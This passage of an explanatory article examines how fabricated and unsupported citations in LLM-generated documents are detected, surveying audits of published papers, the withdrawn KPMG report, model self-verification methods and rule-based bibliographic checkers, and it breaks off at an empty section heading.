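# Checking citations and factual claims in generated documents with search agents

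## What a check of a generated document has to establish

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text that writes by predicting what is likely to come next. People use these models to draft research papers, policy documents and consultants' reports, usually with references. Some references are to works that do not exist, and others are to real works that do not contain what the draft attributes to them. In some drafts, every reference is sound but a figure is wrong. Checking a generated document means finding such errors before a reader relies on them. Here, the "writer model" is the model that produced the document, and the "checker" is whatever gives a verdict on it, whether a person, a program that queries databases or another model.

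### One sentence, three questions

Suppose a model writing about exercise produces this invented sentence: "Okafor and Lind (2021) found that a daily half-hour walk lowers systolic blood pressure by 6 points." The reference list gives a title, a journal and a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article.

Suppose a generated document cites a paper for the claim that a daily walk lowers blood pressure by 6 points. An existence check determines whether the paper exists and whether its title, authors, journal, year and DOI are correct. A support check determines whether the paper contains what it is cited for. A truth check determines whether a daily walk lowers blood pressure by 6 points, based on all the available evidence, cited or not.

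Any one of these checks can fail while the other two pass. Suppose the paper is real but came out in 2019, not the year listed, and the DOI leads to an article on knee surgery. The existence check fails because the reference is faulty, but a reader who tracks the paper down will find the 6 points in it, and that figure may be correct. If the paper is real and correctly listed but its subjects were swimmers, support fails, although a trial of walking may have found exactly 6 points. If the paper does report 6 points, from forty volunteers, a checker that opens only that paper will pass the sentence even if five larger trials have since found 2.

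The checks are not fully independent. If Okafor and Lind never wrote anything of the kind, the reference is fabricated and there is no text to check for support, though the sentence could still be true.

The checks also involve quite different work. An existence check needs the work's bibliographic record from a database such as Crossref or PubMed. A support check needs the text of the work, which may be behind a paywall. A truth check needs a search of the literature, and the checker can't tell from the document when to stop searching.

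### Why the false references look right

In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. One answer was a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*. The article does not exist, although the journal is real, Chitturi and Raghunathan are real researchers, and the title resembles a real one. The model had blended several genuine entries into a new, perfectly formatted one.

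Niimi then checked 100 generated records in computer science by hand. Among those that matched a real work at least in part, accuracy rose steadily with the work's citation count, and above roughly 1,000 citations the model reproduced the details almost word for word. This is one model and a small sample, but other studies found a similar pattern for recent works, which, like obscure ones, appear rarely in the training text. Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models without search and could not confirm between 11.4% and 56.8% of their references, depending on the model. All ten did worse when the prompt asked for "recent" works than when it asked for "seminal" ones. *GhostCite* (2026) found that the share of generated references that were false rose from about 28% for works dated 2000 to almost 99% for works dated 2025.

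Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical account of this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it has little to go on if it met the fact once or never in training. They show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. They argue that models keep guessing even after later training because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score.

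Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, suggested that references differ from birthdays. They saw no statistical reason for initial training to produce false references, because publications tend to appear more than once in training text. Niimi's results suggest that this reasoning holds for famous papers but much less for rarely cited ones.

Kalai and colleagues also prove something that bears on who should do the checking. They turn the model into a judge, which accepts any statement to which the model assigns a high enough probability, and compare the two error rates. Leaving out small correction terms,

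rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of errors in judging validity.

The error rate for judging is measured on a test set that is half valid statements and half errors. So producing valid text is, in this sense, harder than recognising it, and a model might catch its own errors when it rereads what it wrote. But the inequality does not guarantee that the model's judgments are accurate. When the model lacks the fact altogether, both error rates are high.

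### What a search agent can do that a bare model cannot

A model without search tools can use only what it learned in training and the text in the prompt. Its verdict on the Okafor and Lind reference can therefore reflect how plausible the reference looks, and fabricated references look plausible too.

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, gives this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." To check the blood-pressure sentence, an agent might first query Crossref for the DOI. If the record describes an article on knee surgery, the agent might search for the title instead, find the paper under another year, open it, and look for the 6 points in the results. If the paper gives only the readings before and after, the agent can run code to calculate the difference. It can then search for later trials. Each step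 depends on what the last one returned, which is the main difference between an agent and a program that performs the same lookup every time.

Models with web search can still get citations wrong. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three such models the titles and authors of 931 real papers and asked for complete reference entries. The models got 83.6% of the individual fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for highly cited ones, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the models still relied on memory. Adding a separate step in which the model revised each entry against an official record raised the share of fully correct entries to 78.3%.

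Models also make up web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), these accounted for between 3% and 13% of the addresses that models cited. Deep research agents, which search the web and then write a long cited report, had the highest rates. When the models used a link-testing tool to correct their own output, under 1% of addresses failed to open, though an address that opens shows only that the page exists.

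### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker can raise a false alarm by flagging a correct reference or claim, or miss an error by passing a wrong one. Recall is the share of the document's errors that the checker flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. Suppose 10 of a document's 100 references are wrong, and a checker flags 12 references, 8 of which are wrong. It has made 4 false alarms and 2 misses, so its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and its precision is 8 out of 12, or 67%.

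Recall or precision alone can mislead. In *GhostCite*, bare models judged 50 valid and 50 invalid references. One model, ERNIE, flagged all 50 invalid references, for a recall of 100%, but it also flagged 44 of the valid ones, so its precision was 53%. Flagging every reference would have given a precision of 50%.

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checking tools on 104 references, 33 of them problematic. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but raised 36 false alarms. HalluCiteChecker raised only 20 false alarms but caught only 18 of the problematic references. Both had a precision of 47%, because HalluCiteChecker flagged fewer good references and fewer bad ones in about the same proportion. Which tool is better depends on who is affected by its mistakes. False alarms are tolerable for an author cleaning up a draft, but not for one facing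 a venue that penalises fabricated references.

### How many fabricated references reach print

Two audits that appeared in May 2026 each covered about 2.5 million papers, but their counting methods differ too much for their totals to be added or averaged.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked references in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and published the results as a letter to *The Lancet*. The papers came from PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text articles. Of some 126 million references, the team could check the 97.1 million that had a DOI or a PubMed number. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they fetched the record behind each identifier, compared it with what the citing paper claimed, filtered the mismatches, and searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar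 for the rest. They counted a title as fabricated if none of the four contained it, and recorded an ordinary error if the work existed under another identifier. They used AI to separate fabrications from formatting differences such as abbreviated titles, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

An audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one. By 2025 the rate had risen to one in 458, and over the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. Most of the affected papers had only one or two. The University of Eastern Finland, which employs a member of the audit team, reported in its announcement *International AI-assisted audit* that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

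The system's precision was 91%, which is high given that only about one in 24,000 of the references verified was fabricated. A checker that caught all 4,046 fabricated references but wrongly flagged just one good reference in a thousand would also have raised about 97,000 false alarms, giving it a precision of 4%.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at 111 million references from PubMed Central and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, three collections of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. They matched references by title rather than by identifier. A first pass against two databases matched 95.1% of references. Removing items that were not academic works and re-reading garbled titles reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%, and a Google Scholar search found some of the rest. Even before language models, a small and steady share of titles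 went unmatched because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. The researchers used that share as a baseline and counted only the excess above it, without declaring any particular reference fabricated.

By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The headline figure of 146,932 for 2025 assumes that the trend to August continued through December. An estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, and 85.3% of those in a set of bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal versions.

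Both audits cover PubMed Central, but their counts there differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in that archive for August 2025 alone, twice what the *Lancet* team found in more than three years. Much of the gap probably comes from the *Lancet* audit's reliance on identifiers, since its count excludes any fabricated reference without a DOI. It also excludes any that its filters removed. Zhao and colleagues' title-based method can wrongly count a real work as fabricated if the citing author garbled its title. The *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' figure as an estimate that depends on its baseline. Both audits show a steep rise from mid-2024.

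Neither audit proves that a language model wrote any given reference. The *Lancet* team says that paper mills (businesses that sell manuscripts), deliberate misconduct and changes in which journals the archive covers may also have contributed to the rise. Zhao and colleagues found higher rates of nonexistent references in arXiv subfields where abstracts bear more signs of machine-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with those signs. This makes language models the most likely main cause of the rise, but the evidence is about populations of papers. Both audits check only whether references exist. Zhao and colleagues consider real references that fail to support the text to be more common and harder to detect, but no comparable count of those exists.

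### A consultants' report

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve their customers. It withdrew the report in June 2026. By then the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had told the *Financial Times* that the report's descriptions of their AI were untrue or misleading, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

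GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* goes through the report's 45 references one by one. GPTZero sells a citation checker and has an interest in finding errors, but it published its verdict on each reference, so readers can judge for themselves. It found five that pointed accurately to a real source, 28 with a paraphrased title or invented details, and 12 too vague to trace. For the 33 traceable ones it also labelled support: 12 sources supported KPMG's text, 7 did so in part and 14 did not. Only one of the five accurate references fully supported its passage. Of the 16 that GPTZero called hallucinated, six led to a source that did. (Most of those 16 are faulty references and not fabricated ones, since GPTZero found a likely original for each.)

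A source can exist without supporting the claim it is cited for. The UBS reference names a real magazine article about the bank's use of a Microsoft AI platform, but GPTZero found no description of AI agents in it, and UBS called KPMG's claim "factually incorrect", according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*. KPMG also wrote that the airline Emirates had a chatbot named Sara that could change passengers' flights, but Sara is a robot assistant that cannot do this. That passage had no footnote, so a checker that works only through the reference list would have missed it.

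GPTZero inferred from the pattern of errors that a language model had produced them. KPMG said only that it was investigating and that it expects its staff to validate content and verify sources.

### Four views of what should do the checking

Some propose that the model that wrote the document reread it and correct any errors it finds, without outside evidence. Others would use bibliographic databases and fixed rules, so that the same reference always gets the same result and no model can rationalise a false match. A third group wants an agent to search for every reference and read what it finds, because bibliographic records are incomplete and don't show what a paper says. The most ambitious proposal is an agent that tests the document's claims against the wider literature, regardless of what the document cites.

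The first dispute is whether a checker needs evidence from outside the model. Those who think it does disagree about whether a claim supported by its cited source can still deserve a flag. Figures are a separate problem, because two correct figures for the same quantity can differ. Anyone who relies on search has to say what the checker should do when a search returns something false or planted. False alarms were common in Badalova and Mayr's trial, so all four camps also have to decide whether a verdict may stand before a person has reviewed it.

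## The view that a model can check its own text

Supporters of having a model check its own draft accept that models invent references. They argue that the model often has the information needed to identify an invented reference, and that asking it the right question can elicit that information.

One reason to believe this is that judging a finished claim is a narrower task than writing it. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 65B, an early model from Meta, for lists such as politicians born in Boston. About 17% of the names it listed were correct. When they asked a separate question about each name, the model answered about 70% of the questions correctly. Similarly, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but answered "Chicago" when asked where she was born. Writing the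 list required finding names that met two conditions at once, while the question required a single fact. The inequality that Kalai and colleagues proved between errors in writing and errors in judging supports the same conclusion.

The other reason is that asking a model the same question several times reveals its uncertainty. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) explain this in *SelfCheckGPT* with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a high probability because Messi appears so often in its training text. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely. The model picks one and writes it just as fluently, so a single answer doesn't show the reader that the model was uncertain. Over ten answers, the model keeps calling Messi a footballer but gives Smith different professions.

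### Self-critique

The most direct method takes three prompts. The user asks the model to write the text, then shows it the text and asks it to find errors, and finally asks for a new version that addresses the criticisms. The user can repeat the last two prompts as often as seems useful.

Self-checking has a mixed record even in mathematics, where researchers have studied it most. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Huang and colleagues in which models often did worse after criticising themselves without outside help. The paper's own experiment is more encouraging. The researchers let seven models start on a problem, stopped each after about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), had another model plant an error in the working, and let the first model carry on as if the error were its own.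 In one problem, a worker's overtime rate was 1.2 times her normal rate, and the planted error changed this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated the pay using 1.5, then wrote that the problem gave 1.2 and corrected its answer.

Llama solved 96.4% of a set of school-level word problems when left alone, and 43.1% after an error was planted in its working. R1, a model that DeepSeek trained to reason at length, fell only from 96.4% to 89.3%. So some models do catch errors in their own working, and R1 caught most of them. But the word problem was in the prompt, so a model could check its working against it. A draft with a fabricated reference usually contains nothing to check the reference against.

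### Sampling several answers

SelfCheckGPT, the method that Manakul and colleagues published in March 2023, turns the Messi and Smith observation into a score. The checker gives the writer model the original prompt another 20 times, with the randomness of its word choice turned up. It then takes each sentence of the original text and asks a model, for each of the 20 new texts, whether that text supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and an unclear reply as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average:

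score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀) / 20

A sentence that 17 of the 20 texts fail to support gets 0.85, and the checker treats it as probably false.

Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human readers found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured how well the scores ranked false sentences above true ones, on a scale where a perfect ranking gets 100. SelfCheckGPT got 93, while random scores got 73 because false sentences were so common. In the reverse task of picking out the true sentences, SelfCheckGPT got 67 and random scores got 27. Agreement between samples therefore predicted truth much better than chance, but many sentences that the samples agreed on were wrong.

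The best version used ChatGPT to compare the texts, so GPT-3 did not do the whole check itself. GPT-3 did almost as well when it compared the texts. With four samples, its scores for whole passages had a correlation of 0.73 with the human scores, compared with 0.76 for ChatGPT's.

### Asking a model who wrote its references

References suit this approach well because each one comes with facts that a model should be able to state if it has learned about the work. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) compared asking a model directly whether a paper exists with asking indirectly, by requesting the names of who wrote it. They borrowed the indirect question from police interviewing, where detectives question witnesses separately and ask for a description, since witnesses can easily agree on a "yes" but will struggle to invent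 the same details.

They illustrate the test with the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". To the direct question, the model answers that the paper exists. The checker then asks who wrote it, three times, each in a new session so that the model can't see its earlier replies. Agrawal and colleagues print replies with three different sets of authors:

- Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein
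- Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai
- Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff

Next, the checker gives the model two lists at a time and prompts it to estimate their overlap from 0 to 100%, ignoring small differences such as middle initials. The model's estimate for the first two lists was 0. The third list shares no name with either, so the average over the three pairs is also 0, and the test marks the title as fabricated. For a famous paper, the three lists would match and the score would be close to 100%.

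To test how often this works, the researchers had each of six models produce 1,000 titles on computer science topics. They counted a title as fabricated if a Bing search for the exact words found nothing, a rule that matched the judgment of four human experts on at least 99 of 100 titles. By that rule, 47% of GPT-4's titles were fabricated. When one real and one fabricated GPT-4 title were picked at random, the author question gave the real one a higher score about 88% of the time, and the best direct question, repeated ten times, did so about 89% of the time. The author question had a clearer advantage with ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and neither method worked well on the smallest models.

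The test misses a fabricated title that suggests an obvious author. GPT-4 invented a book, *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. When asked three times who wrote it, the model named Hillier and Lieberman every time, because they wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. This gap is serious because many fabricated titles blend real ones.

The test also raises false alarms, because changing answers show only that the model can't reliably name who wrote a work, which can happen with a real but obscure paper as well as an invented one. A faulty reference with a real title and the wrong year would pass, because the test covers only authors. Agrawal and colleagues suggest adding questions about year and venue, but note that the same paper may appear as a preprint, at a workshop and in a journal, all in different years. They call their methods "only partially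 reliable and impractically expensive", and say that someone who only wants to detect false references would do better with a publication index. They were interested in the sign that the model already contained the information, which would make fabrication partly a fault in how models produce text.

Naser found the same pattern in much newer models with a simpler test, which asks for the reference list again. Of the references that a model gave in only one of three runs, 28.6% matched a database record. Of those it gave in at least two runs, 88.9% did. Comparing different models also worked, with a match rate of 16.5% for titles that only one model gave and 95.6% for titles that three or more gave. Filtering by repetition is useful when collecting references for a literature review, where losing some good ones is acceptable. It is less useful for checking a finished document, because more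 than a quarter of the references that appeared only once were real.

### Chain-of-Verification

The method that Dhuliawala and colleagues proposed in September 2023 combines a critique with separate questions. One model does all four steps:

1. It writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and plans questions that would test the facts in it. If the draft dates the Mexican-American War to 1846–1848, a question might be when the war started and ended.
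3. It answers the questions.
4. It compares the answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

The third step matters most, and the researchers tried several forms of it. In the "joint" form, the model plans and answers the questions in a single response, with the draft in its context, and tends to copy the draft's errors into its answers. In the "two-step" form, a new prompt contains the questions but not the draft. In the "factored" form, each question gets its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either. "Factor and revise" adds another prompt for each question to check whether the answer contradicts the draft.

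They tested these forms on biographies by Llama 65B, using an automatic score for the percentage of individual facts supported by retrieved text. The plain drafts scored 55.9, the joint form 60.8, the factored form 63.7, and factor and revise 71.4. The biographies also got shorter, from an average of 16.6 facts to 12.3. By these figures, a typical biography had about nine correct facts before and after, while the number of wrong ones fell from about seven to between three and four, so the method worked mainly by deleting errors.

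On the lists of people, the two-step form removed correct names as well as wrong ones. The share of correct names rose from 17% to 36%. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of correct names also fell by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. An author would not want a checker to remove a third of the correct references along with the false ones.

The wording of the questions also mattered. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the names were correct with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues also noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes/no question, whether it was right or wrong. This suggests checking a reference by asking "Who wrote this paper?" rather than "Did Okafor and Lind write this paper?", although GPT-4 did about equally well with both kinds of question in the experiment by Agrawal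 and colleagues.

These 2023 experiments all used long-outdated models, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. The idea that a checker should not see the draft while it answers remains more relevant.

### The same model with a fresh start and the source files

Recent supporters of the view still use the same model as writer and checker, but the checker no longer works from memory. It starts with an empty context (the text available to a model as it works) and is given the sources and a narrower job. Zhang, Han and colleagues published the most developed version, *VeriHarness*, in October 2026. They used one model throughout partly because a company whose best model wrote the text has no better model to check it with.

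VeriHarness starts from ten separate attempts at the same task. One copy of the model, the "disagreement resolver", looks for claims on which the attempts differ and opens the source files to settle them. A second copy, the "consensus challenger", looks for evidence against claims on which all the attempts agree, and for requirements that they all missed. Neither sees the other's work. A third copy starts fresh, reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and revises it. The copies can also use 18 short guides, which the researchers call skills, that describe the common errors in each kind of document and how to look for them.

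Suppose the task is to report a company's 2025 revenue. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft report, a third takes 120 million from the final report, and all three label the figure as US dollars. The resolver finds from the version history that the final report replaced the draft, so 120 million is right. The challenger checks the currency, even though it was the same in all three attempts, and finds that it should be euros. A majority vote would have got both the amount and the currency wrong.

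Zhang and colleagues tested the system on five sets of office tasks, including legal and banking questions, spreadsheets and computer code. The scores are averages over the five sets, each on its own scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Same model with the files, free to revise, no set procedure | 50.7 | 53.1 |
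| VeriHarness without the skills | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| VeriHarness | 53.4 | 56.1 |

The gains over one attempt are 6.2 points for Gemini and 6.4 for Claude before rounding. Across tasks, they range from 4.2 points for Claude on spreadsheets to 11.7 on professional questions in banking, law and consulting.

Zhang and colleagues give four reasons to expect a model to find its own errors. Several attempts produce alternatives that a single attempt misses. A checker with a finished text can focus entirely on testing particular claims. It has the same files and tools as the writer, but uses them to test a specific claim that is now in doubt. It can also use the skills to learn where errors, including omissions, tend to occur.

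The results support some of these reasons more than others. Removing the skills lowered the score by more than two points with either model. Merging the resolver and the challenger into one context lowered it by only 0.8, and none of the versions tested let the checker keep the writer's context. Majority voting, which uses the ten attempts but none of the files, raised the score by less than a point.

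In the same research, agreement was an unreliable sign of truth. On the professional questions, Claude's ten attempts agreed completely on 917 claims, all of which SelfCheckGPT would have passed, but 34% of the agreed answers were wrong. On the 775 claims where the attempts differed, at least one attempt was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

The challenger never rejected an answer that all ten attempts had right, but it let many shared errors stand. In about 70% of those cases, it checked an intermediate result, found it correct and stopped, while the error was in a later step. When the researchers let the model write new skills from its past failures, two separate runs produced the rule that a recalculation that matches the earlier attempts does not confirm them.

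VeriHarness shows that a model can usefully check its own work when it has the sources. This is a weaker claim than the one made in 2023, that a model could do so from memory alone. None of the VeriHarness tasks was to check citations. The checker had files in a folder but no internet access, so it could not have found out whether a paper exists.

### Training models to verify themselves

Other researchers have tried to train models to judge their own answers better. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. Such training usually rewards a model when a program finds that its answer matches the known one. Chen and colleagues instead rewarded the model only for correctly judging whether its own answer was right. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers so that a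 model could not do well by always approving.

The models then judged solutions written by a different model. The smallest was right 46% of the time before training, still 46% after training to solve problems, and 62% after training to judge. For the largest, the figures were 64%, 69% and 70%, so training it to judge helped barely more than training it to solve problems. The models trained only to judge were about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them, and the largest used about a quarter as much text.

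These results complicate the argument from narrower tasks, because the smallest model got better at solving problems without getting better at judging solutions. If judging were simply the easier part of writing, it should have improved at both. The inequality from Kalai and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a judge built from the model's internal probabilities, and a model may not use those well when asked for a judgment.

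The experiments concern reasoning problems, not citations. A model can recheck its answer to a mathematics problem by working through it again, because the question contains all the necessary information, but it cannot establish by reasoning alone whether Okafor and Lind published a paper on walking in 2021.

### The model must have the fact or be able to look it up

This view depends on the model knowing enough to check what it wrote. Dhuliawala and colleagues say that the gains from their own method are limited by what the model knows. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) examines how models perform near that limit when checking references. It uses a test set of 2,526 references, with most of the false ones made by altering real records, and has twelve models judge references from memory. The models were not judging their own text, but they relied on memory, as a model does when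 it checks itself.

Some models did well. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 90.6% of the false references and 15.4% of the good ones. GPT-5.1 flagged 83.7% of the false references and 41.1% of the good ones. Almost every model had the most trouble with references that gave a real title the wrong authors or changed a word or two of a real title. To catch these, a model has to remember the exact record, because judging general plausibility doesn't help.

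Nearly all the good references in the main set were from 2021 to 2023. On a second set, with papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose to 75.9% because it treated papers missing from its training data as nonexistent. The same error affects the repeated-question test. The two Claude models with the most recent training data did about as well on the newer papers as on the older ones. Kim and colleagues could not determine whether these models were better at allowing for gaps in their training data or had simply been trained on the newer records. Changing only the wording of the prompt also shifted a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

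A newer model will recognise more papers, but some papers will always have come out after its training ended, and these are among the ones models most often get wrong when writing. A model can more easily check for errors that are visible in the document itself. It can add up a column of figures again, or notice that the abstract gives 6 points and the results section gives 2, without knowing the subject.

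## The view that bibliographic records and fixed rules should decide

Publishers and libraries keep records of most published work, so a checker can settle many questions about a reference by looking it up. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that references are unusual among the text a language model generates, because each field has a correct value that a publisher's database usually holds. On this view, a model should at most split the reference into fields such as title, authors and year. A program then compares these fields with the record and applies fixed rules to reach a verdict.

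Supporters want verdicts that other people can reproduce. Two people who run the same rules on the same copy of a database get the same result, and an author who disputes a flag can see which field did not match which record. A model's verdicts are less stable. In tests by Kim and colleagues, rewording the prompt alone shifted false alarm rates considerably. Lookups also cost little to run.

### How a program checks a reference

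The program first splits the reference into fields. Citation styles order the fields differently and authors leave some out, so most checkers use a trained model for this step. If the reference has an identifier such as a DOI, the program then fetches its record. It also searches by title, because many references have no identifier and some have the wrong one. The pipeline in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) looks up the DOI in Crossref, then takes up to five title matches from Crossref and up to five from Semantic Scholar, a free index of over 200 million papers.

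Before comparing the fields, the program has to remove differences that don't matter. Rao and Callison-Burch put titles in lower case, stripped accents from surnames and listed 141 names for the 40 journals and conferences in their study. Even so, when they compared full author lists instead of only the first surname, 310 more entries failed, and in 27% of these the names were right but formatted differently. For example, a simple program would treat "Ó Séaghdha" and "Séaghdha, Diarmuid Ó" as different surnames, although a reader can see that they are the same.

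The last step is to score the agreement and apply a threshold. Naser weights the title at 0.6 and the authors and year at 0.2 each. The pipeline in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* gives half credit for a year that is off by one, which is sensible because a paper can appear online in one year and in print the next.

Comparing the whole bibliographic record catches far more false references than testing whether the DOI works. In the main test set of Kim and colleagues, a DOI test flagged 21.8% of the false references and 4.3% of the good ones. Their own rule-based program, bibtex-updater, flagged 82.0% of the false references and 5.1% of the good ones. They developed it alongside the test set, so these figures are a best case. The program's results were inconclusive for 14% of the references, which the researchers counted as passes. Among the rest, it flagged 99.2%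 of the false references and 5.6% of the good ones, so nearly all the false references it missed were inconclusive cases.

### A working DOI that leads to the wrong paper

Suppose the Okafor and Lind reference has the title "Daily Walking and Blood Pressure in Adults", but its DOI leads to an article on knee surgery by two other people. A checker that tests only whether the DOI works will pass the reference.

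A checker that reads the record can score it. The AtomGPT reference checker, which Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) evaluate in *Hallucination Detector*, rates the agreement of each field from 0 to 100 and combines the ratings:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

A score of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 means "partial", and anything lower means "likely hallucinated". If the knee surgery article gets 30 for its title, 0 for its authors and 20 for its journal, the total is 18 + 0 + 3 = 21. The DOI clearly belongs to another work, but Okafor and Lind may still have written the cited paper, so the program searches for its title.

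If the search finds that exact title by Okafor and Lind, published in 2019 in the journal cited, the score is 100. The reference has the wrong DOI and year but is not fabricated. The AtomGPT checker would mark it as verified because its formula ignores the DOI and the year. Kim and colleagues treat a real DOI attached to the wrong details as an error that a checker should flag.

The search might instead find only "Daily Walking and Blood Pressure in Older Adults", by different authors. With 88 for the title, 0 for the authors and 50 for the journal, the score is 52.8 + 0 + 7.5 = 60.3, just enough for "partial". The score doesn't show whether someone garbled a real reference or a model invented one.

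*CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) separates two decisions: whether the reference is correct as written, and which work, if any, it refers to. The system offers a correction only if the evidence points to a single work. Otherwise it flags the reference and leaves the correction blank. Rules settle the clear cases and a model judges the rest, so the system only partly follows the view that records and fixed rules should decide. But when the researchers removed the rules and separate steps and asked the same model for a single overall judgment from the same records, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 84.1 to 64.3 out of 100.

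### A checker that runs on a laptop

*HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) goes further and uses no generative AI. The program extracts the reference list from a PDF, and a small model trained to label text picks out each title. The program then compares the title with local copies of DBLP (computer science), arXiv, and the ACL Anthology (language technology). Everything runs offline, so a reviewer can check a confidential manuscript without uploading it. A paper took about 7 seconds on a recent MacBook Pro and about 35 seconds on the slowest laptop tested. Reading the PDF took most of that time.

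Conference organisers can also use one fixed version of the databases and share it with reviewers and authors, so that everyone gets the same verdicts. An author whose valid reference is flagged can then send proof that the work exists.

The program accepts a title if its similarity to a recorded title is at least 0.9, where

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed ÷ length of the longer title)

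Adding "Older" to the walking title takes six edits, counting the space, and makes it 48 characters long. The similarity is 0.875, which is too low to count as a match. The same change to a 100-character title would give about 0.94 and pass. Loosening the threshold would let more altered titles through, while tightening it would flag more good references with typing errors.

Sakai and colleagues match on titles alone because authors' names and journal names are often shortened. But this lets through references that pair a real title with the wrong authors, which is a common error. Tong and colleagues examined 423 false references from real papers and could trace 252 of them to a real work. In 185 of those 252, only the authors were wrong.

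Sakai and colleagues confirmed that their program finds fabricated references already known from earlier work, but they did not measure how often it wrongly flags real ones. Badalova and Mayr tested it alongside four other tools and found that extraction errors, incomplete records and gaps in the databases limited how well such tools work. The program checks references against three collections centred on computing, so it will raise many false alarms for a paper that cites medical trials or books unless the user adds other databases, which the program allows.

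### One hundred known fabrications

Neralla and colleagues tested the AtomGPT checker on 100 fabricated references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. GPTZero had found the references, and its staff had confirmed by hand that they were fabricated. The checker labelled 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and 6 as verified. If "partial" counts as a flag, the checker caught 94%. The set contained no genuine references, so the experiment did not measure false alarms.

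The scores for each field are more informative. Fabricated titles averaged 62 for agreement with the closest real paper, while the listed authors averaged only 8. Models write titles that resemble real ones but rarely list the people who wrote those papers. The formula nevertheless gives titles more than twice as much weight as authors.

All six misses had titles that matched a real paper almost perfectly. In two, most or all of the authors matched as well. In another two, only a third of the authors matched, but the high title score compensated. In the last two, the program could not read any authors. The formula replaces a missing field with the title score, so a reference with a perfect title and no readable authors or journal gets 60 + 25 + 15 = 100. Neralla and colleagues suggest treating missing authors as a reason not to verify the reference. Tong and colleagues apply a similar principle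 to database records, treating a field missing from the record as neither confirming nor contradicting what the reference gives.

The AtomGPT checker also loses some of the repeatability that makes this approach attractive. It uses a language model to split each reference into fields, and the split can vary from run to run. It then queries Semantic Scholar live, and a reference scores zero if the service is overloaded and returns nothing.

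### Works that no database lists

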